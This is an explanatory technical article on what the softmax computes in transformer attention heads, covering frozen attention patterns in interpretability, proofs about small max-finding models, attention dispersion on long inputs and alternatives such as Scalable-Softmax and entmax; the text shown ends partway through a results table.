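# What softmax normalization computes in transformer attention heads

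## How an attention head works and what freezing its pattern removes

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Most of its arithmetic happens separately at each token position. Only attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones, through many small units called attention heads that work in parallel. A head gives each available token a score, uses the softmax function to turn the scores into shares that sum to one, and copies information from the tokens in proportion to their shares.

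People who analyse trained transformers often record the attention weights a head produced on one input and then treat them as fixed numbers. This makes the rest of the head easy to analyse, but it leaves out the softmax, which is the only place in a head where tokens compete. Because the weights sum to one, they can't all rise together. Some heads do their main computation through this competition, for example by picking out a maximum, counting, or holding one token down by favouring another.

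### From tokens to a weighted sum

The model first turns each token into a vector. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position, and every layer reads from the stream and adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. A single head works in a much smaller space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions.

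Take one head, at one position. The head multiplies the residual stream there by a matrix W_Q, which gives the query q. At every position j that it can attend to, it multiplies the residual stream by two other matrices: W_K gives the key kⱼ, and W_V gives the value vⱼ. The query and the keys settle where the head attends, and the values hold what it will carry back. In the terms of Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, a collection of techniques for building algorithms into a transformer by hand, the head then computes attention scores sⱼ, attention weights aⱼ and a weighted sum r:

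sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

r = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Here d is the number of entries in a key, and n is the number of tokens the query can attend to. The second line is the softmax, and the sum under its fraction bar is the softmax denominator. The head then multiplies r by an output matrix W_O and adds the result to the residual stream. All the heads in a layer do this in parallel, and their outputs add up. (Textbooks usually stack the heads' results and multiply the stack by one large matrix, which Elhage and colleagues show is equivalent.) A head's attention pattern is the full table of weights it produces on one input, with a row for each attending position.

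Language models also apply a causal mask, which sets the score of every later token to minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so a position attends only to itself and earlier positions. The weights on these positions are all strictly positive. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) notes that the softmax producing next-token probabilities can never output an exact zero either.

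So a head cannot abstain. At every position it has one unit of weight to hand out, whether or not the text contains anything relevant to it. This is where the BOS token comes in, the beginning-of-sequence token that stands at the start of every input whatever the text says. The mask never hides it and its content never varies, which makes it a convenient place for weight that has nowhere better to go. Elhage and colleagues saw heads treat certain tokens as a default or resting position, with small value vectors there, so that a large weight moved very little. Some of their heads attended to the special start token whenever they found no match for the pattern they responded to. (Such resting places later got the name attention sinks.)

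### Two circuits, and the trick of freezing

The score depends on W_Q and W_K only through their product, and the output depends on W_O and W_V only through theirs. Elhage and colleagues therefore split the head into a QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, and an OV circuit, which determines what it copies from there and how that affects the output. In a transformer with a single attention layer and no other layers, each circuit multiplies out into a table with one row and one column per vocabulary entry. For a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table contains some 2.5 billion numbers, but each number has a meaning one can state.

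The split can cause errors. Suppose a head attends from "in" back to "keep" and makes "mind" more likely, as in "keep … in mind", and also attends from "at" back to "keep" and makes "bay" more likely, as in "keep … at bay". Once the head attends to "keep", the effect of "keep" on the prediction doesn't depend on which word the head attends from. The head must therefore also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues frequently found errors of this sort in their one-layer models.

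To justify studying the circuits apart, they propose a thought experiment. Run the model once and record the attention pattern of every head. Run it again, but this time override each pattern with the recorded one. In the second run the weights aⱼ are constants, and the head's output is

a₁ W_O W_V x₁ + a₂ W_O W_V x₂ + … + aₙ W_O W_V xₙ

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j. This is linear in the xⱼ. If an analyst writes some xⱼ as a sum of parts, the output splits into one contribution per part, and the contributions add up exactly. In a model made only of attention layers (and leaving aside layer normalization, a rescaling step) even the logits, the numbers from which the model computes its next-token probabilities, become a linear function of the input tokens.

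Without freezing, each xⱼ affects the output both through its value and through the attention weights, including the weights of other tokens, so there is no single correct way to divide the result among the inputs. This is the main reason analysts freeze the pattern. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which studies full-size language models, freezes the attention patterns and the normalization denominators and replaces the remaining nonlinear layers with a more interpretable substitute, so that one component's direct effect on another is linear and attribution is well defined. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) still uses attribution graphs of this kind to evaluate its own substitute layers.

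Freezing can also help measure how much heads contribute by passing information through other heads. In a two-layer model, a second-layer head can copy onward what a first-layer head has already moved. To measure the effect of these relays, Elhage and colleagues recorded all the attention patterns, then ran the model again with those patterns forced, saving each head's output but replacing it with zeros. Each later run kept the patterns forced and replaced the heads' outputs with those saved from the run before. Each run therefore allowed chains one head longer, and the change in the model's loss measured the value of the added chains. Relays had a small effect in that model. The first layer also had a large effect on where second-layer heads attended, which this method excludes by design because it forces the patterns.

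### Three properties of the softmax

Suppose a head scores three tokens 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Adding the same constant to every score in a row leaves the attention weights unchanged. Scores of 102, 101 and 100 give the same weights as 2, 1 and 0, because the extra factor exp(100) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Only the differences between scores in a row matter. If all the keys share a component, its dot product with the query adds the same amount to every score in the row, so it doesn't affect the weights. This also makes raw QK tables hard to read. Elhage and colleagues note that the entries aren't comparable between different queries and that there is no clearly right way to normalize them.

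**The log ratio of two weights equals the difference of their scores.** That is, log(aᵢ/aⱼ) = sᵢ − sⱼ, with the natural logarithm. The first two tokens' scores differ by one point, so the first weight (about 0.67) is about 2.72 times the second (about 0.24). The third token's score doesn't affect that ratio. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) derives the identity from a slightly stronger fact, that the softmax is invertible up to an additive constant. A complete row of recorded weights is therefore enough to recover all the score differences behind it, but it doesn't show where the scores came from or how the weights would change if the scores did.

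**Each weight depends on every score**, because all the scores enter the denominator. *Manifold Trajectories in Next-Token Prediction* (Lee-Jenkins, 2025) gives the derivatives for next-token probabilities, which use the same function. A weight a rises at the rate a(1 − a) as its own score rises, and it falls at the rate a·b as the score of another token with weight b rises. In the example, the first weight gains 0.22 per point of its own score and loses 0.16 per point of the second score and 0.06 per point of the third. The three rates sum to zero, as the first property requires.

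These rates approach zero as one weight approaches 1. Elhage and colleagues point out that this causes a problem for methods that measure importance by gradients. When a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, small changes to that token's key barely change the attention weights, so these methods assign the key little importance even though it determined where the head attended.

### Temperature

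Temperature is a number T that divides all the scores before the softmax. A standard head has no separate temperature setting, since √d is fixed. But as Lee-Jenkins observes, multiplying all scores by a factor is the same as dividing the temperature by that factor, so a head with longer queries and keys effectively has a lower temperature. Yang and colleagues use this to make a head sharp by scaling up the query.

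| Temperature | Weights for scores 2, 1, 0 | Weights for scores 2, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| towards 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.47, 0.06, 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.42, 0.16, 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.37, 0.33, 0.30 | 0.34, 0.31, 0.34 |
| towards infinity | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |

As the temperature goes to zero, all the weight goes to the token with the highest score, or is split equally among the tokens that tie for it. Theorists call this limit average-hard attention. As the temperature goes to infinity, every token gets the same weight. Equal scores also give equal weights at any temperature. Yang and colleagues build such a head by setting W_Q and W_K to zero, which makes every score zero. Under a causal mask, its output is the plain average of the values so far.

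The softmax weights are the unique set of shares that maximizes the share-weighted average score plus the temperature T times the entropy, which measures how evenly the shares are spread. As T rises, the weights move from concentrating on the highest score toward being equal.

Real heads fall between the limits, and how close they come to picking out a maximum depends on the margin, the gap between the highest score and the next highest. For a single top token, Yang and colleagues quote a bound of 2n·exp(−margin) on the sum of the absolute differences between the softmax weights and those of a perfect selector, where n is the number of scores. At temperature 0.1, the scores 2, 1 and 0 become 20, 10 and 0, so the margin is 10 and the bound is below 0.0003. At temperature 1, the margin is 1 and the bound is about 2.2, which guarantees nothing because the sum can never exceed 2.

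### One changed score

In the earlier example, with temperature 1 and scores of 2, 1 and 0, if the third token's key changes to match the query better and its score rises to 2, the denominator grows from 11.11 to 17.50. This lowers the first token's weight from 0.67 to 0.42, even though its key, value and score are unchanged. Its weight is still 2.72 times that of the second token.

A frozen pattern predicts no fall at all. The recorded weight was 0.67, so 0.67 it stays.

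Adding values to the example shows how freezing the pattern affects attribution. Suppose the three tokens have scalar values of 6, 2 and 0, both before and after the change. On the original input the head outputs 4.48. With the pattern frozen, the first token contributes 3.99 of that, the second contributes 0.49, and the third contributes nothing. But raising the third token's score by 2 cuts the output to 2.84. Even at its original weight of 9 percent, the third token lowers the output, since deleting it raises the output to 4.92. The frozen-pattern attribution misses this effect because a token with a value of zero can affect the output only through the softmax denominator, which freezing holds constant.

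A derivative gives the correct sign for the change in the first weight but underestimates its size. The rate of 0.06 per point implies a drop of 0.12 when the third score rises by two points. The actual drop is 0.24, because the third token takes weight faster as its own share grows.

### What a frozen pattern can and cannot tell an analyst

A frozen pattern is exact on the input that produced it. The recorded weights are the ones the head used, so an analyst can rely on them to divide the output among source tokens and among the parts of each token's value. The pattern also remains correct under any change that leaves the scores alone, such as a change to a value along a direction that neither the queries nor the keys pick up. Ameisen and colleagues compare their frozen model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at a chosen point and becomes less accurate away from it. They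 also acknowledge that their method accounts for the information that flowed between positions but not why the model moved it.

Their simplest example is a prompt that mentions a visit to "Aunt Sally" and later ends with a second "Aunt", which the model follows with "Sally". With frozen patterns, the explanation is that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier. This is true but nearly useless, because it leaves out that the head attended to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. Only the scores contain that information. If the first "Aunt" is changed to "Uncle", the frozen pattern still gives "Sally" the same weight, whatever the real head would do.

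*Legible-by-Construction* (2026) treats the OV circuit, rather than the QK circuit, as the opaque half of a head. It calls the attention map "already legible" because one can plot it and read it. That seems right for where a head attended, but a plot of the weights doesn't show what in the query and keys produced them or how they would change on another input. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) advises caution about treating attention patterns as explanations, partly because heads so often put a lot of weight on the first token.

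*Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) offers indirect evidence of how much a model gains from attention weights that respond to the input. One of its models, MixiT, has attention that does not depend on the input at all, and it did worse than a standard transformer at language modelling. Another, Frozen-QK, keeps its query and key matrices at their random starting values while the rest of the model trains, and it came surprisingly close to the standard transformer. Despite the name, Frozen-QK's attention patterns are not frozen, because fixed matrices still produce a new pattern for each input. The comparison doesn't test freezing as analysts practise it, since MixiT never had a meaningful pattern to record, but it suggests that dependence on the input matters much more than the particular matrices that produce it.

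Researchers have started to study directly why a head attends where it does, which freezing its pattern leaves out. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* calls this question a crucial part of finding circuits, and traces the low-dimensional signals that cause attention between a given pair of tokens. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) use the fact that a score, before the softmax, is bilinear, meaning that it is linear separately in the residual streams at the query and key positions. They break each residual stream into features, which are directions that stand for interpretable properties, so the score becomes a sum of terms, one for each pair of a query-side and a key-side feature. This explains the scores but not yet the weights, because a token's weight also depends on the other tokens'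 scores. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find which competing tokens mattered, so for now they look for them by hand.

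## Finding the largest number in a list of four

The softmax is easiest to study in a transformer small enough to examine completely. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 such models to read four integers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The models differ only in their random seeds. Each has one attention layer with a single head, a 32-dimensional residual stream, and no other layers, so the softmax is its only nonlinear step. The model answers at the last position, where the head can attend to all four numbers.

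There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists, and each model trained on 384,000 random ones. Mean accuracy over all possible lists was 0.9992, so the average model got about 13,000 lists wrong.

### Scores that rise with the number

The QK table of these models has 64 rows, one for each number that can be in the last position, and 64 columns, one for each number the head can score. Gross and colleagues found that this table is nearly rank one, meaning that each entry is close to a row factor times a column factor. They measured this with a singular value decomposition, which splits a table into a sum of rank-one tables ordered by size. The first of these tables had a size of about 7,800 and the second about 13.

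The row factors are almost all equal, so the query number hardly affects the attention scores. The column factors rise with the number being attended to, and each increase of 1 in that number adds an average of 1.236 to the score. Position in the list also hardly matters. Setting the position-dependent part of the scores to zero changed mean accuracy from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

The score of a number k is roughly a constant plus 1.236k. The constant cancels in the softmax, so each integer gets exp(1.236), or about 3.44, times the weight of the integer below it. An integer gets about 1/480 of the weight of one that is five higher.

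The comparison between numbers happens in the softmax denominator, not in the QK circuit. The QK circuit gives 20 practically the same score whether the other three numbers are 3s or 63s, but a single 63 makes the denominator so large that 20 gets almost no weight.

The OV circuit then copies whatever the head attends to. It too is a 64-by-64 table, with a row for the attended number and a column for each possible answer. In nearly every row the largest entry is on the diagonal, and it averages 21.7 logits above the rest of the row, so attending to 20 mainly raises the logit for 20. Splitting attention between 20 and 10 raises the logits for both rather than producing 15. Copying fails for the smallest numbers, up to about 6, but only about one list in 7,000 contains only numbers that small.

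### Three runners-up, and a fourth

These averages are enough to work out what the head does on a given list. The calculation is idealised because it gives every step the average slope of 1.236 and assumes that every number raises its own logit equally well.

| List | Weight on 20 | Largest total weight on any other number |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 15, 5, 3 | 0.998 | 0.002 (on 15) |
| 20, 19, 5, 3 | 0.775 | 0.225 (on 19) |
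| 20, 19, 19, 19 | 0.534 | 0.466 (on the three 19s) |
| 20, 19, 19, 19, 19 | 0.462 | 0.538 (on the four 19s) |

On the first list, the head acts as a soft argmax, putting almost all its weight on the highest-scoring token. On the second, the 5 and the 3 together get less than a hundred-millionth of the weight, but the 19 gets nearly a quarter. The answer is still correct because it is the number with the highest logit, and the largest number's weight of 0.775 is well above the 19's 0.225.

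The margin is much smaller for the third list. Each 19 has less than a third of the weight of the 20, but all three 19s raise the same logit. In general, if a list has r copies of the number one below the largest, the head outputs the largest only if exp(slope) is greater than r, so the slope must exceed ln r. With three copies, the slope must exceed 1.099, and this head's slope of 1.236 is just high enough. With four, the slope would have to exceed 1.386, so the same head would output 19.

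The average slope varies little from model to model (its standard deviation is 0.056), so most of the trained models should fall between these two thresholds. The slope varies more within a model. In the one that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, the rise per integer averaged 1.22 with a standard deviation of 0.13, so some sets of three runners-up may well outweigh the largest number.

The near match between the learned slope and ln 3, the smallest slope that works for lists of four, may be a coincidence. Only 252 of the 16.8 million lists have one largest number and three copies of the number just below it. A training run would have included about six of them, so they would have had very little influence on the slope.

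Models trained on longer lists could test this. Gross and colleagues trained models on lists of 5, 10 and 20 numbers, which reached mean accuracies of 0.9990, 0.9988 and 0.995. They report no slopes for these models, and the accuracies don't show whether the slope rose. A longer list spreads the weight over more numbers, but random lists rarely contain four or more copies of the number just below a single largest one. An idealised head with a slope of 1.236 would fail on about three in ten million lists of five, and on about one in 5,000 lists of twenty. The real twenty-number models fail about 25 times as often as that, so their slope could have stayed the same without noticeably lowering their accuracy.

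### How much of the accuracy the explanation can prove

The account so far rests on summary statistics, which a plausible but incomplete explanation can also fit. Gross and colleagues therefore asked how much of the models' accuracy they could prove from the explanation, and how much computation the proof would take. Each proof consists of a program that takes a model's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the amount of computation the program needs.

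Running the model on every list gives its exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works. This takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations for lists of four, which is feasible, but for lists of twenty it would take about 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. An explanation is useful if it gives a good bound on the accuracy with much less computation. Researchers more often test an explanation by replacing the parts of the model that should be unimportant with zeros, averages or random values, whereas a proof has to allow for the worst possible values.

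The cubic proof is named for the number of operations it needs, which grows with the cube of the number of possible integers. It takes about 2²⁵ operations, some four million times fewer than brute force. The proof uses a property of softmax averages: if a list contains two different numbers below the largest, replacing one of them with a copy of the other moves the model towards a given wrong answer, and the opposite replacement moves it away. The worst case is therefore always a list with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. If the model is right on every such list that can be built from the numbers in a given list, it is also right on the given list.

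The argument must account for how scores determine weights. If it allowed any weights that sum to one, the worst case would put all the weight on a wrong number and the bound would be zero. Inserting a number with a milder value can also do more harm than inserting the one with the worst value, because it may take more weight away from the largest number.

The cubic proof guarantees an average accuracy of 0.953. It supports the division of the model into QK circuit, OV circuit and a direct path from the last number to the output, but it doesn't test the rank-one account, since it looks up every score in the full QK table. Shorter proofs do use that account:

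| Length of list | Measured accuracy | Cubic proof | Proof with rank-one QK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9992 | 0.953 | 0.675 |
| 5 | 0.9990 | 0.941 | 0.682 |
| 10 | 0.9988 | 0.914 | 0.657 |
| 20 | 0.995 | 0.884 | 0.547 |

The rank-one approximation causes only a small part of the drop from 0.953 to 0.675. To avoid a cubic amount of computation, a proof has to treat all numbers well below the largest as one group and assume the worst case for that group. This alone lowers the bound for lists of four to 0.702. Replacing the QK table with its rank-one approximation, plus an allowance for error, lowers the bound by less than three further points.

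Part of the loss comes from near-ties. In the worst case, a smaller number's row in the OV table can favour a wrong answer over the right one by about 43 logits. A number one below the largest gets about a third of the largest number's weight, so it could favour a wrong answer by about 13 logits, while the largest number may favour the right answer over the closest wrong one by as little as 7. For a number three below the largest, the possible effect falls to about 1 logit. To stay short, the proofs don't check individual rows, so they count any list whose second-largest number is too close to the largest as a failure. In the model examined most closely, this ruled out 6.9 percent of lists. The proofs also combine worst cases that never occur together, such as the most attention any small number could draw and the most harmful value any small number could have.

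The remaining loss comes from showing that the rest of the QK table is harmless. In the same model, once the researchers had removed the main components, the remainder could change the difference between two scores by at most about 0.33, roughly a quarter of one step. Establishing that directly requires multiplying out four matrices, which is the computation the proof is meant to avoid. Their best shortcut guaranteed a limit of only about 1.0, and the one needing the least computation guaranteed about 17, or fourteen steps. With shortcuts of this last kind, the bound fell to 0.316. The leftover entries look like random noise, but a worst-case proof has to allow for the possibility that they reinforce one another.

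Running the models on every list shows that they fail on fewer than a third of them, so the gap measures what the explanation leaves out or can't rule out without much computation. The rank-one account holds up fairly well. It is also supported by a comparison among proofs of the same kind, where models whose QK table was closer to rank one tended to get tighter bounds. Copying is less well understood. Gross and colleagues could not shorten the part of the proof that deals with the OV circuit, and they link this to not knowing how the model copies 64 different numbers through only 32 dimensions.

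That result doesn't quite fit a lesson that Jason Gross, who led the work, drew from it. Gross told Filan (2025), in episode 40 of the podcast AXRP, that the nonlinear parts of a network seem to be the hardest to compress. In these models the softmax is the only nonlinear part, but the OV table, which resisted compression, is linear.

Proofs of this kind have not yet been extended to realistic models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) argues that the main bottleneck is having to write a proof by hand for each model and task. It outlines how to build proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activations of many layers with one set of features. Its bound for the full model, a small language model that writes stories, is still too loose to guarantee anything.

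### Moving a pattern to another list

Suppose an analyst runs the idealised head on the list (20, 19, 5, 3) and freezes the attention pattern. The weights are 0.775 on the first position, 0.225 on the second and almost zero on the last two. The head returns 20 because it copies mostly from the first position.

The frozen pattern still gives the right answer on (20, 19, 19, 19), but it greatly overstates the margin. At 21.7 logits per unit of weight, it puts the logit for 20 about 11.9 above the logit for 19. The actual margin is about 1.5, because the two new 19s enlarge the softmax denominator and raise the logit for 19.

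On (20, 19, 40, 3), the frozen head wrongly outputs 20 because the third position keeps the tiny weight it had when it held a 5. The real head puts almost all its weight on 40. This frozen head always outputs the first number in the list, which is the largest, or ties for largest, in about 26 percent of all lists. Freezing this pattern therefore reduces the head's accuracy from near-perfect to about 26 percent. A pattern recorded on a different list would generally do no better. When the four numbers are all different, a frozen head outputs the number in its most heavily weighted position, which is the largest in exactly a quarter of cases.

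## Finding the largest item as the list grows

The four-number models only receive lists of the length they trained on. A head in a language model uses the same matrices W_Q and W_K whether a text has twenty tokens or a hundred thousand. Each extra token adds a positive term to the softmax denominator, so a head that singles out one token in a short text may not do so in a long one.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, studied this with a task called max retrieval. Each input is a set of items, each with a priority drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and one of ten classes drawn at random. The network has to name the class of the item with the highest priority. A small feedforward network processes each item separately, one attention head combines the items into a single vector, and a second feedforward network predicts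 the class from that vector. Only the attention head combines information from different items, so its weights show which item the network picked. Each training input contained between 5 and 16 items.

With 16 items, accuracy averaged 98.6 percent over ten training runs. It fell to 81.3 percent with 256 items, 53.8 percent with 1,024, 22.6 percent with 4,096 and 12.4 percent with 16,384. Guessing would get 10 percent. The priorities came from the same distribution throughout, so only the number of items changed. The head put nearly all its weight on the right item in small sets, but the weights became more equal in large ones, an effect called dispersion.

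### Why the weights have to spread

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose all of a head's scores lie between m and m + d, so that their range has width d, and let t be the temperature. The numerator of any weight is at most exp((m + d)/t). The denominator has n terms, each at least exp(m/t), so it is at least n·exp(m/t). Dividing one by the other gives

weight ≤ exp(d/t) / n

Swapping the two bounds also shows that every weight is at least exp(−d/t)/n. If d and t stay fixed as n grows, every weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n, including that of the highest-scoring token.

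Veličković and colleagues prove that in a transformer with a finite vocabulary, the range d can't grow without limit as the input gets longer. A finite set of token vectors fits inside a closed, bounded region. A feedforward layer is a continuous function, so it maps that region to another closed, bounded region. An attention layer outputs weighted averages, which stay within the region spanned by the vectors it averages. The queries and keys at every layer, and therefore their dot products, stay within bounds that don't depend on the input's length.

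The argument holds only if position information is also bounded. Rotary position embeddings, a common choice, rotate queries and keys without lengthening them, so the bound still holds. ALiBi, another scheme, subtracts a penalty proportional to distance, so scores have no lower limit and the theorem doesn't apply. An ALiBi head can keep its weight on nearby tokens at any length, but this helps little in finding a maximum that could be anywhere. The theorem also doesn't apply to heads that see only a fixed window of recent tokens, and they have the same limitation.

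How soon dispersion sets in depends on d. Veličković and colleagues ran Gemma 2B, a small open language model from Google, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens and found an average range of 5.69 across its heads. Since exp(5.69) is about 296, a head with that range can't give any one of 10,000 tokens more than about 3 percent of its weight. It can't give any token half its weight once there are more than about 300 of them. (The same arithmetic makes weight leak away from an attention sink on long inputs.)

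The ranges varied widely around the average, from 2.28 to 14.78 in Gemma 2B and up to 32.74 in the larger Gemma 7B. With a range of 14.78, one exponential can be 2.6 million times another, so a head could still put more than 99 percent of its weight on one token out of 10,000. A head's range also depends on the input, and extreme scores are more likely to occur in a longer text. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) notes that for independent, normally distributed scores, the expected range grows like the square root of log n. The exponential of such a range still grows more slowly than n, so this growth doesn't prevent dispersion. The theorem therefore guarantees that every such head eventually disperses, but this could happen after a few hundred tokens or after many millions.

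Training does little to widen a head's range beyond what the training lengths require. As the top weight approaches 1, the gradient that would raise the top score further approaches zero. Veličković and colleagues suggest this as one reason the measured ranges are so modest.

Dispersion also forces the network to make mistakes as n grows. If one set contains a high item and n − 1 copies of a lower item, and another contains n copies of the lower item, the head's outputs on the two sets differ only because of the weight on the high item. Once that weight is too small for the computer's number format to register, the outputs are identical, so the network must be wrong about at least one of the sets. In the experiment, errors appeared at much smaller n.

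### How large the margin has to be

Suppose the highest score beats every other score by at least a margin g. Each of the other n − 1 exponentials is then at most exp(−g/t) times the top one. Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025), in *SSA*, state the resulting bound for a temperature of 1, and with a general temperature it reads

top weight ≥ 1 / (1 + (n − 1)·exp(−g/t))

For a given margin g between the top score and the next highest, the top token gets the least weight when all the other n − 1 tokens tie at g below it. In that case, it gets half the weight only if g/t, the margin divided by the temperature, reaches ln(n − 1). To get 90 percent, g/t must be higher by ln 9, or about 2.2. The required g/t therefore grows like log n, increasing by about 0.69 each time the input doubles in length.

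| Tokens | Margin needed for half the weight | Margin needed for 90 percent | Top weight if the margin stays at 4.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 9.1 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 11.4 | 0.013 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 16.0 | 0.0001 |

(The margins are for a temperature of 1 and the worst case of tied competitors.)

On 16 tokens, this head puts 0.90 of its attention on one token, which looks like a soft argmax. Freezing the pattern treats that 0.90 as a property of the token, but the value holds only when the token is compared with those other fifteen. The same rule applied in the four-number models, where the slope had to exceed the logarithm of the number of runners-up.

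Finding the largest item is harder than the table suggests, because as the list grows, the gap between the top two items shrinks while the gap required increases. With n priorities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the two highest is 1/(n + 1), which is 0.059 for 16 items and 0.00024 for 4,096.

### Theorems that assume hard attention

Much of the theory of what transformers can compute assumes hard attention, the zero-temperature limit of the softmax. Theorists have used hard attention to build transformers that match brackets, reproduce n-gram models and run programs in small special-purpose languages. Whether these results carry over to real transformers depends on whether a softmax can imitate hard attention at every input length. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) works out when it can.

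The obstacle is a lemma that Michael Hahn proved in 2020. It applies to softmax transformers whose parameters don't depend on the input length n, whose position embeddings are bounded, and whose feedforward layers can magnify a difference only by a limited factor. In these transformers, changing one input token changes any output by at most an amount proportional to 1/n. Under hard attention, one token can change the output by a fixed amount at any length. This difference matters when one component feeds another, because a layer built to receive 0 or 1 can't use a signal whose two values are only 1/n apart. Every known way around the lemma drops one of its assumptions.

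Temperature scaling lowers the temperature t as the input grows. For a single layer, Yang and colleagues bound the error of the imitation by the sum of two terms, up to a factor that depends on the size of the inputs. The first term, n·exp(−g/t), comes from using a softmax instead of a hard maximum, and it becomes small once g/t is well above log n. The second is the error from earlier layers multiplied by an amount proportional to 1/t. Lowering the temperature therefore sharpens the choice but also magnifies any inaccuracy in the scores.

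If the margin is constant, a temperature proportional to 1/log n is enough to control the first term. But in many hand-built hard-attention transformers, the margin shrinks as n grows. It is 1/n in a construction that recalls the last bit stored in memory, 1/n² in one that follows a chain of lookups, and 1/n³ in a general scheme for compiling programs. For the 1/n³ margin, the theorem gives a temperature proportional to 1/(n³ log n), which at 1,000 tokens is about one seven-billionth, up to a constant factor.

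**Rounding** removes the error after each attention step by using a feedforward network to map approximate values to exact ones. A small network is enough when the value can only be 0 or 1. Rounding to p bits takes a larger one, because a network with ℓ layers of width m can do it only if (2m)^ℓ is at least 2^p. Simulations of this kind use about log n bits, so at a fixed depth the width has to grow as a power of n, and each maximum length needs its own network.

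Unbounded position embeddings let the scores grow. To fetch the value at position k, a head can give position j the score γ(2kj − j²). This equals −γ(j − k)² plus a constant that cancels in the softmax, so positions one, two and three steps from k score γ, 4γ and 9γ lower than k. The exponentials fall so fast with distance that their sum converges. With γ = 3, position k gets about 91 percent of the weight however long the input is. However, the key at position j must contain j², which is a million at position 1,000. Layer normalization is another option, since its original form can enlarge arbitrarily small differences, but Yang and colleagues do not pursue it.

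A hard-attention construction therefore carries over to softmax for inputs up to any chosen length, given a low enough temperature, but one fixed softmax transformer may not work at all lengths. The *Transformer Cookbook*, also by Andy Yang, David Chiang and colleagues, lists which kinds of attention each construction works with. Averaging, reading the first position and looking up a given position all work with softmax. The cookbook lists copying from the previous token only for hard attention, though the simulation paper shows that softmax can do it at a temperature of 1/n. The cookbook also lets position embeddings and numerical precision vary with input length, and lets parameters depend on a maximum length as long as the construction specifies how their number grows.

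### Sharpening the weights

The most obvious remedy for a trained head is to lower its temperature. Veličković and colleagues advise against lowering it to zero, because on large sets the wrong item sometimes has the highest score and would then get all the weight. Their adaptive temperature method lowers the temperature by an amount that depends on the entropy of the attention weights. To find the rule, they collected inputs on which the right item did not have the highest score, found the temperature that gave the right item the most weight for each, and fitted a curve to those temperatures.

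On max retrieval, this method raised accuracy from 53.8 to 57.7 percent with 1,024 items, the largest gain at any list size, and from 22.6 to 24.9 percent with 4,096. In Gemma 2B, fine-tuned to run thirty textbook algorithms, it improved results on nearly all of them when the model also trained with it, but did not work well when added afterwards. A number in those tasks often spans several tokens, and a head that has to read all of them shouldn't focus on one. Veličković and colleagues call the method ad hoc and say their theorem still applies to it.

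Another approach builds the log n rule into the head. Scalable-Softmax, which Ken Nakanishi proposed in 2025, multiplies the scores by b log n, where b is learned, so the exponential of a score s becomes n raised to the power bs. A token that leads by a margin g then outweighs n competitors combined whenever b·g is greater than 1, at any length. This prevents dispersion when the margin is constant, but not when it shrinks like 1/n.

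Entmax replaces the exponential altogether. It gives token i the weight

aᵢ = max(0, (α − 1)sᵢ − τ)^(1/(α − 1))

where α is a setting greater than 1 and τ is a threshold chosen so that the weights sum to one. As α approaches 1, entmax becomes the softmax. For larger α, every token below the threshold gets a weight of exactly zero and adds nothing to the total.

The case α = 2, called sparsemax, is easy to work out because each weight is the score minus a threshold, or zero if the score is below the threshold. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give a threshold of 1 and weights of 1, 0 and 0. Adding ten thousand tokens with scores of 1 or less would not change these weights. If the second score rises to 1.5, the threshold becomes 1.25 and the weights become 0.75, 0.25 and 0. In general, a margin g of up to 1 guarantees the top token a weight of at least g, however many competitors there are. If its weight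 were less than g, every other score would lie below the threshold, so the top token would receive all the weight, which is a contradiction. To keep a fixed weight on the top token, sparsemax therefore needs only a constant margin, while softmax needs one that grows like log n. In max retrieval the margin isn't constant, and the guarantee shrinks as the margin does.

Vasylenko and colleagues compared these methods and their own, ASEntmax, which combines entmax (at α = 1.5) with a scaling that is learned for each head and depends on the input's length and content. They trained 420-million-parameter language models on texts of 2,048 tokens, then tested them on finding a passkey hidden in longer texts.

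| Method | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 99.4% | 11.4% | 0.8% |
| Scalable-Softmax | 99.8% | 92.0% | 75.2% |
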